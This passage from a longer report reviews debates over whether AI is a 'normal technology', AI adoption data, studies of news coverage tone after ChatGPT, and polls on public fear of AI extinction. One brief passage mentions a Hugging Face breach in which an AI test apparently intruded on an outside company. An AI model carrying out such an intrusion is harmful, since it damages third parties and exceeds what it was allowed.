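4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, and firms, habits and laws change to suit it.

A sudden advance in invention has little effect until the other steps follow, and each step can only happen so fast. Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis it was meant to predict. In 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI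 agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability was lagging, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Electricity shows how slowly a new technology can spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

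The pause letter's signatories had started from a similar observation, that one model could do many kinds of work, and concluded that laboratories should pause training of more powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed because they think the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a pause in training would target the wrong step. They also distrust exam scores as a sign of what is coming. They wrote that GPT-4's bar exam result "tells us remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law", because the exam rewards memorised knowledge.

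Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. A criminal's request to a chatbot for a persuasive email can look the same as a marketer's, so they would rely more on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training than on the chatbot refusing. They also want early-warning systems, reports of AI failures and protection for whistleblowers.

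They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for limits on who can have powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and could fail if a single model leaked. They acknowledge that the opposite approach, spreading AI widely, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They don't rule out that danger but call it "speculative", meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero.

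### How fast people adopted AI

Narayanan and Kapoor named the speed of adoption as a key measure. Generative AI gained users quickly, reaching 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that computers were expensive while a chatbot could be free, and that most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

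The economists behind that survey have repeated it every few months. Their current series, which gives a higher starting figure for 2024, appears in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's column and in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure (American adults aged 18 to 64) | Mid-2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
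| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

These figures allow very different forecasts. The share of work hours in which AI helps would reach a fifth in about eleven years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in less than five if it kept rising by the same percentage. Two years of data can't show which is more likely, and institutions would have less than half as long to adapt if the faster growth continued.

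So far, AI use is widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. A standard exposure measure predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth column notes that such jobs involve sensitive records, an obstacle of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor expected. It also reports that workers with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks, so use may deepen as people learn.

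Other evidence is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only about a quarter of users use AI daily, and that one of three surveys found a fall in use at work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found faster productivity growth in industries with higher adoption, in both Europe and the United States, but could not show that AI caused it. They found no clear link between adoption and changes in employment.

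Adoption figures may never settle the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core of their thesis was its account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact, so it is hard to say what rate of adoption would prove them wrong.

### Risks that don't wait for adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more important.

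A more damaging problem is that some dangers do not depend on ordinary firms adopting AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) broadly accepted the thesis about jobs but not about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They noted that software tools have for years found flaws faster than any person, and that free access to these tools helped defenders.

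AI companies can adopt AI before the rest of the economy does. Amodei wanted a slowdown in 2026 because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, which can happen while most offices still use chatbots lightly.

The Hugging Face breach also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies would discover a system's faults in low-stakes settings before trusting it with more, because the test itself harmed an outside company. However, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion with its own defences, in line with a policy of resilience.

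Few organisations are so well prepared. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan called governments' work on resilience "underwhelming" and wrote that the US government had not yet taken concrete action even on measures both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing. They expected schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

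## Did news coverage become more alarmed?

Andreessen's complaint about hysteria and the critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracted from present harms were both partly about the news. Researchers have since sorted tens of thousands of articles and headlines. They agree that coverage grew enormously after ChatGPT's release but disagree about its tone, mainly because they measured different things.

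### How much coverage there was

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles mainly about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, declined for several years before ChatGPT was released, and then rose sharply in 2023.

News coverage of ChatGPT began to surge about two months after its release. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, counted stories over the first six months. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google announced Bard. American television channels began running stories almost daily at about the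 same time. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered chatbots more than the general cable news channels did. After six months, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of bitcoin peaked, and considerably more than virtual reality or deepfakes.

Newspaper coverage of AI was still growing in May 2023. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, counted headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers and found that the number rose every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023. In Britain, Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, counted 38 headlines in January and 195 in May. Both counts stop in May, so neither can show when coverage peaked. The subject stayed in the news, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles on generative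 AI in Europe's mainstream online media between January 2022 and July 2025.

### The language of danger

More coverage need not be more fearful coverage. To measure the change in content, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They used 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian, ranging from the BBC and Fox News to *Forbes*, *People* and *The Times of India*. They left out sites that required a subscription. Once they had removed duplicates and articles that never mentioned AI in the text, they had 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences about AI. The average number of articles per month had risen from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract says "tenfold", which doesn't match these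 figures.)

The researchers then labelled each sentence by "semantic frame". This is a term from linguistics, and it is narrower than Entman's idea of framing. A semantic frame is a type of situation, such as a warning, a theft or a purchase, with a role for each participant. A program finds the word that signals the situation and then the words that fill the roles. One sentence in the collection asked, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The program labelled it like this:

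| Words in the sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "warning" | Signals the frame *Warning* |
| "artists" | *Speaker*, whoever gives the warning |
| "against using AI-generated images?" | *Topic*, what the warning is about |

Frame labels improve on word counts because one label covers many ways of describing the same situation. For example, "risk", "harm" and "safe" can all signal the frame *Risky situation*. The program applied 420,155 labels, and the researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger, including warnings, weapons, theft and catastrophe.

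The share of articles containing at least one of these danger frames rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards. Some of this increase may be due to length, since the later articles had about a fifth more labels each, and a longer article has more chances to mention a danger. But danger frames also rose by about a quarter as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which length can't explain.

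The share of labels for *Warning* tripled and the share for *Risky situation* nearly doubled. Together, these two frames account for about four-fifths of the net rise in danger frames. Frames for weapons, killing and catastrophe hardly changed as a share of the total. Relative to everything else they wrote about AI, journalists therefore reported more warnings but did not describe more disasters, in a spring when thousands of people signed the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

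A sentence can have a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that detects fraud. So two of the researchers, a computer scientist and a social scientist, each read 400 sentences with danger frames, 200 from before the release and 200 from after. The computer scientist judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The social scientist's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on about four sentences in five. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so increases of 29 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

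They also sorted the sentences by type of danger. Each cell below gives the computer scientist's count first and the social scientist's second, out of 200 sentences.

| What the sentence was about | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity, including extinction | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Particular reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
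| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| **AI as the source of danger, total** | **70 / 62** | **128 / 135** |
| AI as a way to reduce danger | 54 / 57 | 30 / 24 |

Ryazanov and colleagues mainly attribute the change to specific kinds of misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Their counts suggest that vague warnings contributed at least as much. Sentences about crime and particular cases increased by 13 on one reader's count and 19 on the other's, while sentences about the "risks" or "dangers" of AI in general increased by about 30 on both. Sentences about extinction and similar threats also became more common, but their share of the sentences in which AI was the danger fell from about a third to about a quarter. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9%.

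These figures fit the complaint that readers often learned AI was dangerous without learning how, but not the stronger complaint that coverage of extinction had pushed out coverage of every other danger.

The increase in the number of articles mattered more to an ordinary reader than the change in their content. Multiplying the monthly averages by the shares gives about 50 articles with a danger frame each month before the release and about 377 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the greater number of articles, and the rest came from the larger share with a danger frame.

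The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the Statement on AI Risk, so they include the reaction to the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement. They also leave out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which many politicians and officials read. The mix of sites also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN came from the first six months, and all five Indian sites had published very little on AI before. The average could have risen partly because different sites were writing about AI, not because each site had changed its approach. The researchers did not report danger figures for each site, so we can't tell how much of the rise this explains.

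### Why other researchers found a positive tone

Xian, Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*. They collected 24,827 articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023, and used a computer model to rate the sentiment of each one. The model rated 66% neutral and 28% positive, leaving about 6% negative.

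The collection is skewed towards good news because more than 3,000 of the items came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mostly distribute companies' own announcements. But these press releases don't explain the whole result. Even if all of them had been positive, removing them would leave about 18% of the remaining articles positive and about 7% negative.

The rating method is a bigger problem. The sentiment model was trained on Twitter posts, where people tend to make their feelings obvious, and even on those posts its ratings were correct only about 74% of the time. Newspaper reports are usually written in a flat style, whatever they describe. The model also gave each article a single rating, which could not show that a cheerful account of a new product ended with a serious warning.

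These measurements could all be correct. Suppose a newspaper reports that ministers will meet technology companies on Thursday, after economists warned that AI could destroy millions of jobs. A sentiment model would probably rate the article neutral because the prose is calm. Someone counting topics would file it under regulation. Ryazanov and colleagues would count it as having a danger frame because of the word "warned". If the headline was "AI could wipe out millions of jobs", a researcher who studied only headlines would class it as a prediction of disaster. A newspaper could publish many more articles like this without changing its average sentiment.

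Xian and colleagues also measured mainly the overall tone of coverage, while Ryazanov and colleagues measured how the tone changed. Coverage can become less positive and still be positive overall, as Sanguinetti and Palomo found in their ten newspapers. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, but positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%.

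The study of semantic frames is better evidence on whether coverage became more alarmed, because it compares the same kind of material before and after the release, and two people checked what the sentences meant. The sentiment study is more useful for showing how much coverage was routine. Xian and colleagues put 19% of the articles under companies' technical development and 13% under business, compared with 16% under regulation and security. The regulation and security articles were the least positive of the four largest topics, with weekly scores that were often around neutral or below.

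Older research also found that press coverage of AI was mostly favourable. Rasmus Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies in which most researchers had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI. In 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which Nielsen directed, found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. The review came out in 2023, so it can't have included much of that year's coverage and is better evidence of how the press covered AI before then.

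*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found a recurring message of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI was certain to have a large effect but nobody could be sure what it would be. That message is neither good news nor bad, so it would be hard to capture with a sentiment score.

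### Headlines

Headlines were more dramatic than the articles. Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. They put 37% under "impending danger", 26% under explanation, 13% under AI's potential benefits and 11% under its errors and misuse. The rest were mostly jokes, journalists' experiments with chatbots, or too unclear to sort. One danger headline, from the *Daily Mail*, read "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk".

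As that example suggests, "impending danger" included job losses as well as killer machines. The study has no earlier sample for comparison, so it can't show that headlines had become more alarming. Alarm wasn't confined to tabloids, though. The *Daily Star* had the highest share of danger headlines, at 50%, but *The Times* had 47%, and the *Daily Mail* had only 29%, though from a small number of headlines.

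Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release. They took one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries (the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany) and scored every headline for "AI anxiety". By this they meant the impression that AI is a kind of alien that acts by itself and that people neither made nor understand. The score combined nine features, including whether AI was the subject of the sentence, whether it did things people normally do, whether the headline referred to an uncertain future, and whether it mentioned dangers such as an uprising.

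The average score rose by 10.59% after ChatGPT's release, but it fell by 6.82% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI were less prepared to cover it calmly. The *Münchner Merkur*, the *Manchester Evening News* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published very little on the subject before the release. They increased their coverage the most, and their scores all rose.

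The explanation is plausible, but the 61% is probably misleading. It is larger than the increase at any of the four regional newspapers for which the researchers discuss a figure (16% to 59%). The likely reason is that the mix of newspapers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, in north-western Spain, had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers. The reported totals imply that it published about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and only about a third afterwards. As the other newspapers' share grew, the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style.

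The score also measures more than anxiety. A harmless headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would earn points for its uncertainty about the future and for addressing the reader. The nine features are also only loosely related, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, when researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The results are more convincing evidence that a newspaper with experience of the subject could cover ChatGPT calmly. *La Voz de Galicia* mostly wrote about local people and organisations that were using AI.

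Scores at both the national and the regional newspapers began to fall in March 2023. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI in journalism, had told the Tow Center about a similar pattern, in which coverage of a new technology starts with promises, splits into predictions of catastrophe and utopia, and becomes more measured after a few months. Three months of data are too few to confirm this, especially since the Statement on AI Risk came out at the very end of that period.

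### Which dangers, and where

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a larger study that covers the period after spring 2023. It draws on 31,252 articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported harm or possible harm from AI and sort those harms into seven categories. The model's sorting matched the researchers' own well on a sample of 300.

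It found negative effects in 12,385 articles, about 40% of the total. That is close to the share of articles with danger frames in the earlier study, but the two methods are too different for the similarity to mean much. The table shows the share of the 12,385 articles that mentioned each of four kinds of risk, and one article could mention several.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
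|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Extinction belongs to a fifth category, which covers failures of AI systems and dangerous abilities. Israel had the highest share of articles in that category, at 21.4%, followed by the United States at 20.0%. Articles about extinction must have made up a smaller share, since the category also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safety rules are easy to get around. Inequality, jobs, fraud and cyberattacks received more attention in all six countries. This is further evidence that existential risk did not dominate the news, at least over the whole period. The researchers did not report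 yearly figures, so the total could hide a short burst of stories about extinction in mid-2023.

The risk with the least coverage was over-reliance on AI and the loss of people's ability to make their own decisions, at 9.3%.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they identified, because many were behind paywalls or no longer online. Their results, like those of Ryazanov and colleagues, mostly describe news that is free to read.

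News coverage also differed by country in how much it treated AI as a danger. In Xian and colleagues' sample, regulation and security was the largest topic in Canada (35% of articles) and Britain (31%). In India, 38% of articles were about companies' technical progress, and in the United States the largest topic was business.

Political differences were clearest in the United States. Allaham and colleagues compared 69 American outlets, using political bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 36.7% of the risk articles from left-wing outlets and 25.7% of those from right-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared more often in risk articles from right-wing outlets (36.1%) than in those from left-wing ones (24.9%).

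The subjects of the articles help explain that second result. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour and that a false face recognition match had led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Both sides were alarmed about bias, but they disagreed about who its victims were. In coverage of dangerous AI systems, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots' weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction.

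Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers in Britain. The contrast with the American articles may reflect a real difference between the countries, or it may arise because the American articles were published later, when AI had become more of a party issue. It may also come from the method, because headlines rarely have room to specify whose bias is meant, and two newspapers with opposite complaints could be grouped under the same theme.

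### Who was speaking

After ChatGPT's release, journalists quoted people more. In Ryazanov and colleagues' data, the frame for statements grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of all labels, and the frame for leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, grew from 0.6% to 1.1%. The researchers worry that this gave the industry even more influence over a subject it already dominated. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, similarly told the Tow Center that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say" the technology will do.

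Vicsek and colleagues measured how much the choice of sources affects an article's tone. Their 208 articles from three leading American newspapers date from July 2021 to June 2022, so they provide a baseline for the paywalled press before ChatGPT but don't measure its reaction. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. *The Wall Street Journal* emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles, and *The Washington Post* in only 29%.

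Coverage varied even more with who was quoted. Benefits were more prominent in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such people. Of the articles that quoted politicians or government officials, 63% emphasised costs, as did 56% of those that quoted former employees of technology companies. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which emphasised costs.

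This suggests one way coverage could become more alarmed without any change in journalists' own opinions. In spring 2023, the people making news about AI included a prominent former Google researcher, senators who wanted regulation, and thousands of signatories to an open letter. Even executives, who had been reliably optimistic, were now warning about their own products. A reporter who quoted these people accurately would have written more about danger. No study here has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the large rise in reported warnings.

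The subject matter of 2023 was unusual for these newspapers. In 2021 and 2022, the complaint they reported most often was that AI did not work well enough, which came up in 53% of articles. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Superintelligence rarely came up, and then usually when someone was criticising the idea as hype.

Opinion pieces show more clearly who was making which argument, because their writers choose their own subjects. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics divided the pieces among themselves and judged whether risk was part of the main argument. Thirty-one pieces concerned short-term risks (concrete problems such as biased face recognition), 11 concerned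 long-term risks (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence), and 32 made no argument about risk. The number of pieces jumped from January 2023, and those on short-term risk increased the most.

Computer scientists helped write 15 of the pieces, more than academics from any other discipline, but none of the 11 on long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none of them.

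Many professors of AI signed the Statement on AI Risk, so computer scientists in general did not dismiss the danger. Sweden is a small country, and a few energetic writers can determine the pattern in a sample of only 11 articles. But national debates often work that way. Readers of Swedish opinion pages encountered the existential argument through a handful of academics, most of whom did not build AI systems.

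Computer scientists did join the argument about long-term risk, but they argued against the alarm. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a computer scientist, co-wrote the second piece. She later helped conduct the study of the 74 pieces and left the coding of her own piece to a colleague.

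## Did the warnings change what the public feared?

Americans became noticeably more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results since 2021. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

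| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The share of people who were mostly concerned about AI rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and the first week of August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The share with equally mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were mostly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Concern has since stayed within two points of its August 2023 level.

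The single jump suggests that something in those eight months changed people's minds and that the change lasted, but it can't show what caused it. The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all fell within those months, but so did GPT-4's launch and many people's first conversation with a chatbot. The technology itself may have changed people's minds as much as the warnings did. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a comparison of representative samples from 2021 and 2023 that found Americans had become more confident in AI's capabilities. Pew's question is also about daily life, so someone worried about cheating in schools would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

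Greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the jump in concern by itself. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, to 33%, but concern also rose within that group, from 31% to 47%, and among people who had heard a little, from 39% to 58%. In December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little, so growth in the first group would have slightly lowered average concern if nothing else had changed.

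Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 among adults under 30, with all of that rise coming since 2024. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The 2023 warnings are an unlikely cause, since young adults were the least worried age group that year and their concern rose most after the warnings had faded from the news.

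Whether concern reached a plateau also depends on the survey question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among young people, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

### Fear of extinction

Comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare, according to Our World in Data, and few pollsters asked about extinction before 2023. One exception is the Monmouth University Poll (2023), in which 55% of Americans in late January 2023 were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", up from 44% in April 2015. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 poll came before GPT-4 and the pause letter, so at least part of the fear predated that spring's warnings. Worry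 was about as common among people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments as among those who had heard little or nothing.

On 3 April, less than two weeks after the pause letter, the pollster YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. People on social media objected that earlier questions had primed respondents, since one asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another mentioned "profound risks". YouGov therefore ran a second poll. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In this poll, 46% were again very or somewhat concerned.

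The second poll also gives reasons for caution about such answers. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI alone. AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers that autumn.

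YouGov (2023) put the extinction question to 1,989 adults again on 20 November. By then Hinton had left Google, hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement and the British government had held its summit. The share who were concerned was 43%, down three points. That fall is too small to mean much, but concern had certainly not risen by a large amount. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The pause letter could have raised concern before the first of these polls, but the polls show no further rise after the later warnings.

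Other pollsters got very different totals in 2023 because they asked about different things. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, reported in the magazine Reason, found that 61% of adults thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation. In a survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the extinction statement. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned that poll, and a "catastrophic event" could fall far short of extinction.

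The polls also differed on which age groups were more worried. In Monmouth's, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The sampling may explain the difference, since Monmouth telephoned a random sample and YouGov used an online panel that people had chosen to join. The wording may also matter, because Monmouth asked about a threat that could "eventually" arise, and that may sound more plausible than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about. Whatever the reason, any single figure should be read with caution.

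By 2026, fear that AI would end humanity had increased among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same events, so political loyalties probably affected how people reacted to them.

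Two new polls came out that September, after the breach at Hugging Face and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered one, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the other. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

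People can fear AI without wanting politicians to deal with it first. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that people who disagreed with the extinction statement most often said that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Respondents may have believed what they told the pollster, but expecting extinction had almost no connection with their political priorities.

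### Support for a pause

In its poll of 3 April, YouGov (2023) also asked about the six-month pause. The question mentioned the open letter, its more than 1,000 signatories from technology and their fears, but included no argument against a pause. Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause. In the second April poll, YouGov tested the effect of the wording by giving each respondent one of three versions of the question. One had no arguments, one repeated the original, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research. The research group AI Impacts later collected results from several pollsters.

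| Poll in 2023 | What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Messages for and against a pause on AI research | 51% | 25% |
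| AI Policy Institute | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Support differed little between the three versions, but with about 330 people reading each one, YouGov could not have detected a gap of a few points. Yet support for the original wording fell by eight points in about a week, so the sample or question order may have mattered more than the arguments. Another YouGov result on AI Impacts' list shows 80% in favour and 19% against, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Adding legal enforcement probably reduced support somewhat, though the AI Policy Institute's respondents also read about a different kind of pause.

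In all of these polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) also reports that support exceeded opposition across different framings of the question. But the pause that pollsters asked about had no obvious downside for respondents. In September 2026, Americans still wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

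### Was there a moral panic?

Marc Andreessen called the alarm of 2023 a moral panic. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) list five signs sociologists use to recognise a moral panic. Concern grows, people turn against whatever they blame, they broadly agree about the threat, they exaggerate it, and the panic starts suddenly and soon fades.

The psychologist Amy Orben describes panics about technology as a repeating cycle. Worries build up around a new technology, and politicians respond by paying for research. The researchers start from scratch instead of building on studies of earlier technologies, and before they have finished, a newer technology sets off the next panic.

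Most theories of moral panic give the news media a central part, but few researchers have checked whether people who see more alarming coverage become more alarmed. Dubèl and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested this for ChatGPT. They surveyed the same Dutch adults several times during 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven news organisations published between January and October. After removing careless answers, they had 1,212 respondents in the January–February survey and 750 in the September–October one.

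The researchers estimated how much news about ChatGPT each person had seen. They knew how many days a week the person used each outlet, and they counted the articles that outlet had published in the four weeks before each survey. In simplified notation, the exposure of person *r* at survey *t* was

$$\text{Exposure}_{r,t} = \ln\left(\sum_i \text{days}_{r,i} \times \text{articles}_{i,t}\right)$$

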